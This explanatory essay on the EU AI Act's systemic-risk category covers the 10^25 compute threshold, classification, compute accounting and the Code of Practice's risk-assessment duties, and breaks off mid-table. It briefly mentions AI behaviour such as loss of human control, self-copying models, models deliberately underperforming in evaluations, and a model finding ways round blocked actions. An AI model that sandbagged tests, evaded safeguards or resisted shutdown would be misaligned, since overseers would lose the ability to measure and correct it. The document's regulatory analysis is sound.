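The AI Act defines systemic risk, whereas the Digital Services Act lists systemic risks without defining the term. Under point (65) on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have "a significant impact on the Union market", because of either "their reach" or negative effects that have already happened or are "reasonably foreseeable". The effects that count are those on fundamental rights, public health, public security, safety and society in general. It must also be a risk "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which runs from the company that trains a model, through the companies that build products on it, to the people who use those products.

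A risk must meet all three conditions, so one that could do great harm still falls outside the definition if it fails any of them. The July 2026 amendment did not change this wording. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the amendment changed only one existing definition in Article 3, that of a safety component, and added two definitions of company sizes.

The European Commission's *Recital 110* page gives the Act's examples of systemic risk, which are not exhaustive. They include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. The recital also mentions concerns raised in international discussions, such as help with weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and harmful bias.

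### From risky uses to powerful models

Lawmakers added the systemic risk category late. Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, traces its history from the Commission's 2021 proposal, which regulated AI by use, banning some uses and setting strict rules for high-risk ones. Under the proposal, a company that supplied a model for someone else's product only had to cooperate with the product's provider.

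The Council of national ministers adopted its position on 6 December 2022, days after the launch of ChatGPT. It wanted to extend some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI, but a provider could have avoided them by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms of use. In June 2023, Parliament went much further. It wanted the developers of all foundation models, as general-purpose models were usually called then, to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law.

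The negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December 2023. They dropped Parliament's risk duties for most models but kept similar ones for the most capable, under the new heading of systemic risk. According to Kutterer, they took this structure from the DSA, which also reserves its heaviest duties for a top tier. A provider may argue that its model poses no such risk, a right that resembles a procedure in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest technology companies.

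Google had opposed any such tier. Its *non paper AIA tiered approach* (October 2023) argued that thresholds based on size, users or compute would fail to identify risk, and that the Act should cover general-purpose AI only in high-risk uses. Google had an obvious interest in avoiding the duties, but it was right that popularity and risk are different. Its alternative tied the rules to declared uses, so it would miss the danger of someone asking a chatbot for help with a weapon, which no provider would declare as a purpose.

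### When is a risk "specific" to the best models?

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This definition only compares models with each other, so a model can have high-impact capabilities even if hardly anyone uses it and it has had no impact.

Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP* summarises legal researcher Theodoros Karathanasis's argument that the terms "high-impact" and "significant impact" are unclear and repetitive. He thinks they leave doubt about where a risk has to come from and how far it has to affect the internal market. He fears that providers will exploit this doubt, for instance by conceding that a risk is significant but denying that it is systemic.

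Other critics call the definition circular. The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* describes it as "somewhat tautological", and Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, calls the definition of high-impact capabilities "recursive". The Commission's page on the guidelines for providers supports this criticism by equating the most advanced models with "those that pose systemic risks". If that were the whole definition, the most advanced model would pose systemic risks just because it was the most advanced. The conditions about the market and the value chain keep the definition from being entirely circular, but much still depends on the meaning of "specific".

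Hacker and colleagues set out three ways to read it. A risk could be specific to high-impact capabilities if:

- it belongs to a category of risk that only the most advanced models pose;
- its level is markedly higher in the most advanced models than in others;
- it comes from any capability that the most advanced models have, even one that older models share, such as writing text.

The category reading would exclude almost every risk, because older models can already help people spread disinformation or plan a cyberattack. Kutterer notes that most of the dozen risks listed in OpenAI's March 2023 safety report on GPT-4, then its best model, had already appeared in smaller predecessors. The new one was that GPT-4, when connected to other tools, could find dangerous alternatives to things its safeguards blocked. Kutterer also asks why the law should leave out known risks, since these could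 become systemic later.

If a risk counted as "specific" to high-impact capabilities whenever it came from any capability that the best models have, almost every risk would qualify, including false statements and discrimination. Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open definition, but they don't think the Act supports this reading. Article 51 ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and training compute, which would make little sense if the ability to write a paragraph counted as one. The Code of Practice lists narrower capabilities, such as offensive cyber skills, and the Commission's guidelines also treat high-impact capabilities as ones that ordinary models lack.

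They conclude that the reading based on the level of risk prevails. It fits Article 3(2), which defines risk by probability and severity and so makes it a matter of degree. It also fits recital 110, under which systemic risks "increase with model capabilities and model reach".

The readings give different results in an invented example. Suppose people use an AI model to try to make a dangerous pathogen. With an old model one attempt in a million succeeds, and with the best model one in 10,000 does. On the category reading, this risk is not specific to the best model, because the old one also helps a little. If the risk is judged by its level, it clearly is specific to the best model, where it is a hundred times higher. This second result seems sensible, because the old model adds little to the danger.

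Suppose there is also a rival model, slightly behind the best, with which one attempt in 12,000 succeeds. The best model's risk is only 20% higher than the rival's, although both are more than 80 times as dangerous as the old model. The Act does not specify whether the best model should be compared with the rival or the old model. Hacker and colleagues accept that a risk is not systemic if it is roughly the same in the most advanced and less advanced models, however high it is. The pathogen risk therefore no longer meets the definition once a second model poses it, if that model counts as "less advanced", but still meets it if the second model counts as one of the most advanced. The result depends on how many models count as the most advanced, and Article 3(64) gives no number.

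Some of the people who negotiated the Act, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on it, and Carme Artigas, who led the negotiations for the Council, reject the idea that "specific" narrows the risks at all. Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025) wrote their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* to the Commission's vice-president in March 2025, when a draft of the Code made it voluntary to assess many risks to fundamental rights and democracy. They argue that capabilities only determine which models are in the category, and that the provider of any such model must assess every systemic risk, including those to fundamental rights.

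The letter is good evidence of what these negotiators wanted, and recital 110 supports them by including bias and disinformation. But the words "specific to" are in the definition of the risk itself, whereas the rules for selecting models are in Article 51. A court that adopted the negotiators' reading would have to justify giving those words no effect in the definition. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and the Commission's guidelines are not binding.

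### What is an impact on the Union market?

The Act does not define "significant" or give a figure for it. Under the final text, a risk can have a significant impact on the internal market through its reach or through negative effects on health, safety, security, rights or society. This seems to have changed in drafting, as the December 2023 version that Kutterer analysed required both. If thousands of shops use the same model to process orders and it stops working, the failure could qualify through reach alone. A pathogen could qualify through its effects even if very few people use the model that helped to make it.

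Kutterer describes a study for the Commission that assessed Russian disinformation under the DSA by considering both how dangerous the content was and how many people it reached. The more dangerous the content, the smaller the audience it needed to count as systemic. A post that incites people to burn down a particular refugee shelter might qualify with a few thousand readers, while a vague falsehood might need millions. Kutterer thinks the Commission may take a similar approach to AI models, although the method does not transfer directly, because a model's answer goes to one user and a post is public.

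The grammar is also ambiguous, because "having a significant impact" could describe either the models or the risk. If it describes the models, a popular model passes this test once for all its risks, including trivial ones. If it describes the risk, the provider has to examine each risk in turn. The plural "their reach" suggests that the phrase describes the models. But the last part of the definition, about spreading, most naturally describes the risk, which favours reading the middle part the same way. Benifei and colleagues come closer to the first reading, since they treat the systemic risks of a designated model as inherently significant.

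A bigger dispute concerns the definition's reference to the market. The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power. For the rules on general-purpose models, that power comes from Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows common rules to make the internal market work. Hacker and colleagues think this legal basis, together with the Act's roots in product safety law, may explain why the definition mentions the market.

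On an economic reading, a risk must affect trade, prices, jobs or some other part of commercial life. Suppose housing charities in twenty countries use the same model to give free advice, and it gives worse answers to people with foreign-sounding names. Thousands of people miss out on help they are entitled to. Nobody has bought or sold anything, so the harm counts only if somebody can show that it had an economic effect, such as higher rents.

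Hacker and colleagues prefer a constitutional reading, in which law creates and regulates the Union market and fundamental rights are among the rules that constitute it. On this reading, systematic discrimination damages the market by breaking those rules, so the housing advice counts without any calculation of rents. They point out that the definition refers to an impact "due to" negative effects on fundamental rights, that the Act lists protecting those rights among its aims, and that its rules on high-risk uses go well beyond commerce. They concede that the wording is not conclusive, since it still requires a market impact in addition to the harm.

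The comparison with the DSA helps their case, because that law also rests on Article 114 but has no market condition in its list of systemic risks. The legal basis therefore did not require the legislature to put one into the AI Act, and it doesn't require a court to read the condition narrowly. But the constitutional reading leaves the phrase almost nothing to exclude, because any serious violation of rights across the EU would affect the market by definition. Hacker and colleagues would themselves delete the phrase in a future revision.

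The choice between the readings may matter less often than it seems, because most large-scale discrimination also has economic effects. As Hacker and colleagues note, biased hiring software keeps employers from finding the best candidates, and biased credit scoring keeps people from getting loans. The economic reading would mostly exclude harms in settings that involve no payment, such as public debate, free advice and private life.

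### Spread along the value chain

The value chain condition mostly describes common exposure to one supplier, rather than contagion between companies. Hacker and colleagues contrast the "horizontal" spread of harm among a platform's users with the "vertical" spread from a model into the products built on it. Suppose a model leaves the same security hole whenever a programmer asks it for a login page. If five hundred software companies use the model, each passes the hole on to its own customers. The companies get the hole from the model, not from one another, and an attacker who discovers it in one product can try it on all of them.

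Recital 110 mentions the risk of contagion, in which one event could set off a chain reaction affecting up to "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". This is only one example among many, so a risk can be systemic in the AI Act's sense without a cascade.

A pathogen made with a chatbot's help is an awkward fit for the condition that a risk can spread along the value chain, because one person uses one chatbot and the disease then spreads by infection, without any other product. The Code of Practice nevertheless includes biological weapons among the four risks that every provider of a model with systemic risk must assess. The most plausible justification is that the dangerous ability spreads along the chain, since any product built on the model may offer the same help. But the condition then excludes very little. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model as one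 that can be built into many products, so nearly every such model can pass on its faults.

### When the frontier moves

The AI Act compares a model with the "most advanced" models, so the result can change whenever someone releases a better one. Suppose hospitals in several countries built the best model of early 2025 into the software that summarises patient records. By the end of 2026, several newer models are far ahead. The hospitals still use the old model, an error in it would still affect the same patients, and the developer may have moved its best engineers to other work. Yet because the model no longer matches the most advanced, its risks may no longer be systemic under the Act.

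Hacker and colleagues call this the moving target problem. It doesn't arise in the same way under the DSA, where a platform leaves the top category only if its own user numbers fall or the threshold changes. Hacker and colleagues also describe the opposite problem, that nobody can tell which models are the most advanced if progress stalls and many developers reach a similar level.

The presumption based on training compute reduces the problem, because a model's training compute doesn't fall as the model ages. A provider can still try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models, but the Commission has a lot of room to reject this argument. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the criteria are qualitative, the provider has to supply the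 evidence, and the standard of "the most advanced models" is deliberately broad because it is expected to evolve.

If the comparison moves with the most advanced models, older models drop out of the category even though they may still be dangerous. One could avoid this by fixing the comparison at a date, such as August 2024, when the Act entered into force. Every later model that matched the best of that month would then permanently count as having high-impact capabilities. But capabilities that were rare in 2024 become cheap and common, so the category would grow every year until it included small companies whose models did nothing unusual.

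A threshold that moves with the most advanced models is easier to defend for some risks than for others. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack will choose the best model available, so an older one adds little danger once a better one is on the market. But hospitals depend on the model they have installed, and a better one elsewhere doesn't make that model safer.

### Why tie the term to the frontier?

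The narrow definition keeps the number of regulated companies small. Kutterer argues that the rules target a few companies but benefit everyone who builds on their models. A small firm that makes dental software cannot test whether a large language model would help somebody build a weapon, but the model's developer can test this once for all its customers. Smaller developers, whose models are mostly weaker than ones already on the market, avoid an expensive assessment that would probably find little new.

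The other main argument is precaution. According to recital 111 on the European Commission's site, a model's abilities may become clear only after its release. Researchers and criminals have had time to find out what older models can do, but not a new frontier model, which may be part of thousands of products by the time a harm appears. Requiring the developer to look for dangers beforehand makes more sense when less is known about them.

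Carey agrees that the concept works this way but considers it a bad basis for law. Financial supervisors can study well-documented crises, such as the one in 2008, while the systemic risks of AI models are still largely speculative. In Carey's view, the Act therefore uses systemic risk as a stand-in for uncertainty, and its thresholds give providers no guidance on which harms to prevent. That goes too far, because recital 110 and the five kinds of harm in Article 3(65) give some guidance. But Carey is right that a test based on past models always lags behind, since whoever revises it can only look at capabilities that already exist.

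The frontier test also relies on other rules to deal with weaker models, which they sometimes do. Hacker and colleagues use "nudification", in which ordinary image models produce fake nude pictures of real people, as an example of severe harm that needs no frontier model. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act's list of prohibited practices to ban, subject to certain conditions, AI systems that generate or manipulate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. But the ban came only after the harm was widespread and covers a single kind of misuse, whereas the systemic-risk duties are supposed to make companies look for a wide range of harms in advance.

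Hacker and colleagues accept practical reasons for limiting who must carry out assessments, but not for defining systemic risk as something only the most advanced models can pose. Combining the limit with the definition creates a problem for the Commission, which under Article 51 can also designate a model whose impact, rather than its capabilities, matches that of the most advanced models. If the Commission designated a mediocre model because millions of people use it, the provider would have to assess and mitigate systemic risks. But the provider could reply that its model has no high-impact capabilities and therefore, under Article 3(65), no systemic risks to assess.

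## How is a model classified as posing systemic risk, and is training compute a good test?

Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities unless the provider shows otherwise.

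This presumption matters more in practice than the rule behind it. Article 51 also mentions benchmarks and other technical tools for evaluating capabilities, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) leave these for later delegated acts. Until the Commission adopts one, a company can use only the compute figure to judge whether its newly trained model will be classified as posing systemic risk.

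### From notice to rebuttal

The European Commission's *Article 52*, which follows the text as amended in July 2026, sets out the procedure. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. Companies reserve chips and money for a large training run well before it starts, so the guidelines expect them to estimate the total training compute beforehand and to notify the Commission at that point if the estimate is above 10^25 floating-point operations. A company whose estimate is lower must keep track of the total for as long as it develops the model.

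An early notice, given before training, contains little about risk because there is no model to test yet. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) point this out in *Training Compute Thresholds*, one of six studies by outside experts that the Joint Research Centre published in October 2025. They suggest a short first notice, a fuller one after training and another when the model is final.

A provider can contest the presumption with its notice by arguing that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. Under the guidelines, it should submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model doesn't exist yet, and the evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The further a model is above the compute threshold, the harder the presumption will be to rebut.

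A provider can't avoid this classification by adding safety measures. If a model could explain how to make a nerve agent but its developer has trained it to refuse, the Commission still treats it as posing systemic risk. The refusals count later, as one way of reducing that risk.

The duties apply while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end on the day it informs the provider, but it can reopen the case if the facts change. A provider that had to notify before training can also send new information later, according to the European Commission's answers to common questions.

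### Designation and the 10,000 business users

The Commission can also designate a model itself, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientific experts. It may do this when a provider should have notified and didn't, in which case it can also impose a fine. It may also designate a model that is below the compute line but seems equivalent to those above it. *Annex XIII* lists what the Commission must consider:

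- the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or its cost, duration or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmark results, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the internal market
- the number of registered end-users

Only the reach criterion has a numerical threshold. The Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the internal market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A model that reaches this threshold isn't automatically classified as posing systemic risk, because the Commission still has to decide, taking the other criteria into account.

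Counting businesses can misjudge a model's reach. Suppose 12,000 small accountancy firms use one model to draft letters, while a single bank uses another for a chatbot that serves 20 million customers. Only the accountants' model meets the presumption, although a faulty answer could reach far more people through the bank. The bank's customers may not count as registered end-users either, since they registered with the bank. A model that anyone can download may have no registered users at all.

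*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez, 2025) instead defines reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model, through its own app or other companies' software. It addresses risks such as bias, which become serious when many people use a model, even if the model is far from the frontier.

A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment after six months, and every six months after that, if it has new and detailed reasons. Article 52 doesn't give the same right to a provider whose model was classified through the compute presumption. The Commission says only that its decision on a provider's arguments may set out conditions for reconsidering the case. The Commission must publish and update a list of models classified as posing systemic risk, without revealing trade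 secrets.

### Counting the operations

For most large language models of the standard "dense" kind, in which every parameter is active all the time, the guidelines give an approximate formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Running the token through the model takes about two, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

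Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, more than three times the threshold. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on the same data takes 6.3 × 10^24, which is below it. With 15 trillion tokens, a model reaches the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter model would reach it with about 24 trillion tokens.

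The formula works well on real models. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 from the simple version and 4.06 × 10^25 from a much more detailed calculation.

A provider can also estimate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the training time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed it achieved. Training the 400-billion-parameter model on 16,000 chips, each running at 40% of a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, would take about 65 days.

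The guidelines accept an estimate that is within 30% of the true figure in the provider's best judgement. A company that reports 9 × 10^24 may therefore have used up to 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend asking for both kinds of estimate, because a large gap between them could reveal under-reporting. But the two can differ by a factor of two even when a company reports honestly, so under-reporting near the threshold would be hard to detect.

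Many newer models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only a few parts of the model. Erben and colleagues count only the active parameters when estimating training compute. By their method, a model with 600 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active at a time, uses 3.6 × 10^24 floating-point operations to train on 15 trillion tokens. Counting all its parameters would give 5.4 × 10^25.

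Under the guidelines, the total also generally includes any compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

| Counts towards 10^25 | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Evaluations and red-teaming (attempts to provoke harmful behaviour) |
| Generating non-public synthetic data, including data later thrown away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
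| Training of other models whose weights the provider merged into this one | Training of a "parent" model from which this one learned by distillation |
| | Failed experiments and research that only taught the staff something |
| | Training of helper models, such as those that score answers |

These rules can change the result. Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model uses the 400-billion-parameter model to generate ten trillion tokens, keeps the best trillion, and substitutes them for one trillion of the smaller model's training tokens. Generating the text takes about 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 8 × 10^24 operations, which brings the total to 1.43 × 10^25 and puts the smaller model in the category. If the generated text were publicly accessible, the total for the same model would be 6.3 × 10^24. The 3.6 × 10^25 operations used to train the larger model don't count in either case.

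The Commission exempts public synthetic text because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an unsigned industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, proposed leaving out all synthetic data, arguing that companies can't isolate the compute behind the part they end up using. The Commission still counts non-public synthetic data, including discarded samples.

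The Commission says it will review the guidelines as the technology and the market change. It doesn't appear to have done so yet, since its page for them still offers the version of 18 July 2025.

### When another company modifies the model

Thousands of companies adapt existing models, and making each of them assess systemic risks would be pointless. The Commission therefore treats a company as the provider of a modified model only if the change is significant. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

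For the 400-billion-parameter model, a third of the original training compute is 1.2 × 10^25 operations, or further training on about five trillion tokens. A law firm that trains the model on its own contracts would use far less. If the company modifying a model doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of the legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model that already poses systemic risk. A company that exceeds the limit when modifying such a model takes on the full systemic-risk duties. The Commission admits that few modifications currently reach the limit.

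The rule avoids a problem the industry submission raised about an earlier plan to add the two amounts together. Under that plan, a small company could have made a minor change to a model just below 10^25 and become responsible for systemic risk.

But much less than a third of the original compute can change what a model does. Erben and colleagues note that fine-tuning can greatly improve particular skills at modest cost. For example, someone could use 2% of the original compute to train a model on virology papers and make it much better at one dangerous task without becoming its provider.

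The Commission applies a different rule to the original developer. It treats everything the company builds on one large pre-training run as the same model, even if the company sells the result under a new name. Extra compute adds to the model's total, so a model can cross the threshold years after its first release. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and under the same reading, a new release built on one of them may share that deadline.

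### Does compute track capability?

Training compute predicts a model's overall capability fairly well. Erben and colleagues show data from the research group Epoch AI on 231 language models, in which larger training runs consistently led to better prediction of the next token. Compute also predicts average results across many benchmarks, though more weakly.

Training compute does not reliably predict how well a model performs on an individual task. This is a serious weakness in a test of systemic risk, because many of the risks that worry lawmakers depend on a particular skill, such as finding security holes. Two models with the same training compute could differ a lot in that skill if one developer chose better data.

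The link between training compute and capability has also become looser. Developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with fewer training operations, so increasingly capable models can fall below a fixed threshold. Erben and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as recent examples of this greater efficiency. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 also get better results by working longer on each question. Those operations happen when people use the model, so they don't count towards the 10^25 threshold. A company could make its model far more capable by letting it think for ten minutes instead of ten seconds, without changing its legal position.

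Erben and colleagues still think compute is the best measure available before release. Hooker argued in 2024 that small models often outperform larger ones and that neither the EU's 10^25 threshold nor the 10^26 in a former US executive order had a clear scientific basis. Erben and colleagues reply that the threshold should pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that the Commission can designate dangerous smaller ones. This is a reasonable defence of compute as a way to identify the most advanced models, but it depends on the Commission using its power to designate.

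Benchmarks are the obvious alternative to training compute. Another of the Joint Research Centre studies proposes combining a diverse set of them into a low-dimensional measure of capability using principal components analysis, a statistical method that extracts what the scores have in common. A regulator could then see which models score highest, regardless of how they were developed. But a model must be trained before anyone can test it. Even the industry submission, which prefers capability tests in the long run, concedes that models quickly reach the top scores on existing benchmarks and that testing methods vary too much for legal certainty.

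### How many models are above the line?

Developers rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. The figures in circulation are hard to reconcile.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the threshold applied to a handful of models when the Act passed, the Code of Practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, and some estimates put hundreds of models above the threshold within a few years. Using Epoch AI's data, Erben and colleagues projected between 25 and 2,007 models above it for dates between August 2025 and August 2026. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross it in the coming months.

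Some of these sources count models and others count companies, which can each have many models. But the Code's assumption of 5 to 15 providers now looks low. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission sent questions about safety and security measures to companies, including Chinese ones, in late August 2026, and that more than 30 had replied by October. The Commission hasn't named the companies, and some may not have a model in the category.

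### The dispute over raising the threshold

France and Germany pushed in 2025 for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. France had a clear interest because Epoch AI had placed Large 2, from the French company Mistral, above the existing threshold, alongside OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to LexisNexis. The industry submission asked for the threshold to be raised to 10^26, if possible before the duties began in August 2025.

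Erben and colleagues recommend the same figure for a different reason. They think the 10^25 threshold catches too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and that regulators can properly examine only a limited number of models. Other experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, supported revising the threshold in combination with a rebuttal mechanism. Article 52 already lets providers contest their classification, but only "exceptionally", so these experts presumably wanted to make this easier for models that cross the threshold but aren't near the frontier.

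Raising the threshold to 10^26 would take the 400-billion-parameter model out of the category. But the compute used to train notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. If that continues, the largest runs will grow tenfold in about 17 to 20 months, and the new threshold will soon be as outdated as the old one.

Erben and colleagues therefore suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year or tying it to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of that run's compute. The second option would resemble the Basel Committee's scoring of banks, which compares each bank with the others. It would keep the number of regulated models stable, but a company planning a run could no longer be sure whether it would exceed the threshold, because a rival's larger run might raise it.

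Whether the compute threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. To catch every model with a given level of ability, regulators would have to lower it as algorithms improve. If they instead want to learn early what the newest models can do, which fits the Act's definition better, they would have to raise it as training runs grow. Society may also adapt, for instance by using AI to find and fix security holes, and then a level of ability that was once alarming would need less supervision.

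The Commission planned to brief the member states on updating the threshold in September 2025. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note in February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities and criteria for systemic risk among the items to postpone. It wasn't clear whether postponing them meant dropping them for the year. By April, Bertuzzi found that the Commission had still not committed to an update.

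The July 2026 amendment did not change the threshold, which still appears to be 10^25 floating-point operations in early December 2026, about three years after negotiators agreed on it. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president responsible for technology, defended the Act's ability to keep pace and pointed to advice from the scientific panel.

### A clear line in the wrong place

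A company can tell whether its model meets the compute threshold months before release, without waiting for a regulator's opinion. A cloud provider could help verify the compute figure without learning how the model works. No measure of harm has these advantages, and even a model's reach is unknown until people use it.

In return, the law accepts a test that is a poor guide to harm. The developer of a mediocre model above the threshold must assess systemic risks or prove that it doesn't have to, while an efficient model below the threshold may be more dangerous and attract no attention. The second error is more serious, because nobody has to look for dangers in a model that the test misses unless the Commission steps in, whereas a wrongly included company loses time and money and can contest its classification.

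Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, conclude that regulators should use compute to find models that deserve a closer look, but should not rely on it alone to decide which safety measures those models need. The AI Act goes further by applying the duties to assess and reduce risk as soon as a model crosses the compute threshold, even while its provider is contesting the classification. How much the provider must do depends on the risks it finds.

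A higher threshold would make the Commission's power to designate models more important, because designation would be the only way to cover a risky model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 floating-point operations. To use that power well, the Commission needs workable criteria for impact and capability, which its February note proposed to postpone.

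## Which systemic risks must AI providers manage, and how is that enforced?

Once a model falls into the AI Act's systemic-risk category, Article 55 gives its provider four extra duties, which Arab48 summarises. The provider must:

- evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, an organised search for weaknesses and ways to misuse it
- assess the systemic risks and reduce them
- keep records of serious incidents and report them to the authorities
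- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks

An open licence, which excuses the providers of some models from part of the documentation, gives no relief from these duties.

The Code of Practice details which risks to look for and how to test a model, which Article 55 doesn't specify. Article 55 also doesn't set how much risk is too much, and the Code leaves that decision to companies. A company can show that it complies with the Act by signing the Code or in another way. The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote it over nine months, and the full text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

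### Four compulsory risks and an open list

Every company that signs the chapter must assess four "specified" systemic risks.

| Specified risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Helping people to cause attacks or accidents, for example by making a weapon easier to build |
| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model |
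| Cyber offence | Enabling sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, including on critical infrastructure |
| Harmful manipulation | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers |

Under Measure 2.1 of the Code, the company must look for other systemic risks. It starts from the five types of harm in the AI Act's definition. The Code's Appendix 1 gives examples ranging from privacy and critical infrastructure to non-human welfare and the concentration of power. The company lists the risks its model could pose, examines their nature and sources, and decides which are systemic.

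Appendix 1 separates the essential characteristics of a systemic risk from the contributing ones. The essential characteristics repeat the three conditions in Article 3(65), but the Code applies the ambiguous "significant impact" condition to the risk rather than the model. A court could still disagree, and the Code gives priority to the Act's definitions.

The contributing characteristics help a company judge borderline cases. A risk has them if it:

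- grows with the model's capabilities
- grows with the model's reach
- can develop faster than anyone can respond
- can set off other systemic risks or a chain reaction
- is difficult or impossible to reverse
- lets a few people or events cause disproportionate harm

A computer worm that spreads by itself between hospital networks has most of these characteristics. But the Code doesn't weight them or require a particular number of them, so a risk can count as systemic without involving a chain reaction, as it can under the Act.

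### One cyber risk from start to finish

Suppose a company is about to release a model that is good at finding flaws in software. It first needs a Safety and Security Framework, a document that explains how it manages systemic risks. The Framework must be final within four weeks of the company's notice to the Commission and at least two weeks before release. For cyber offence, the company might set three risk tiers:

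| Tier | What the model can do | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explain known attacks | Train the model to refuse malicious requests |
| 2 | Help a beginner break into a small firm's network | Also filter inputs and outputs, and limit security features to vetted customers |
| 3 | Break into well-defended networks by itself | Hold back the model until new safeguards pass outside tests |

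Companies define the tiers themselves, but the Code sets rules for them. For each of the four specified risks, the tiers must be measurable and describe capabilities. At least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached, so the company always has a higher danger level to watch for.

In the Framework, the company must also forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far, and explain its assumptions. For example, if its older models are in tier 1, it might estimate a 50% chance of reaching tier 2 within six months. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy of the Framework, so it can later compare the forecast with what happened.

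Next the company writes scenarios, including one in which a criminal gang without expert hackers uses the model to find an unknown flaw in hospital booking software, locks the files of thirty hospitals and demands a ransom. The company then collects evidence that does not depend on its own model, such as records of past ransom attacks and information about what rival models can do.

When a provider tests its model, it must try at least as hard as a real attacker would to draw out the model's full capabilities. The testers should have access to a version with few or no safety measures, and they must guard against the model deliberately underperforming. Under the Code of Practice, 20 business days counts as enough time for most such evaluations. Qualified outside testers must also evaluate the model, unless the provider looked for them early and found none, or the model is no riskier than one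 that already counts as safe.

Suppose the company has set the threshold for tier 2 at 20 successful break-ins on 100 practice networks, and the model breaks into 17. The Code requires a safety margin, because testers may have missed some of the model's ability and later updates may improve it. With a margin of five, the threshold falls to 15, so the company must treat the model as tier 2.

The company also has to estimate the probability and severity of the harm. Under the Code, it can either give figures, for example a 1% to 3% chance of such a ransom attack each year and €100 million to €500 million in damage, or simply rate the risk "moderate".

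Since the tier 1 safeguards are no longer enough, the company adds filters and restricts the security features. It then has testers try to bypass these measures and assesses the risk again. If the risk is still unacceptable, the company may not release the model. If the model is already on the market, the company may have to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

Anyone who steals a model can remove its filters, so the company must protect the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from employees, the model itself and outside attackers. It must plan for outside attackers such as a group of about ten professional hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A model is exempt from this requirement if a more capable one is already available for anyone to download.

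By the day it releases a model, the company must normally give the AI Office a Model Report. The report explains why the risks are acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail, and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The company doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to approve the report. It must generally update the report every six months while the model remains among the company's most capable.

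Four months later, a gang gets past the model's filters and attacks several hospitals. The company must tell the AI Office within a period that depends on the harm and starts when the company learns that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start that period.

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
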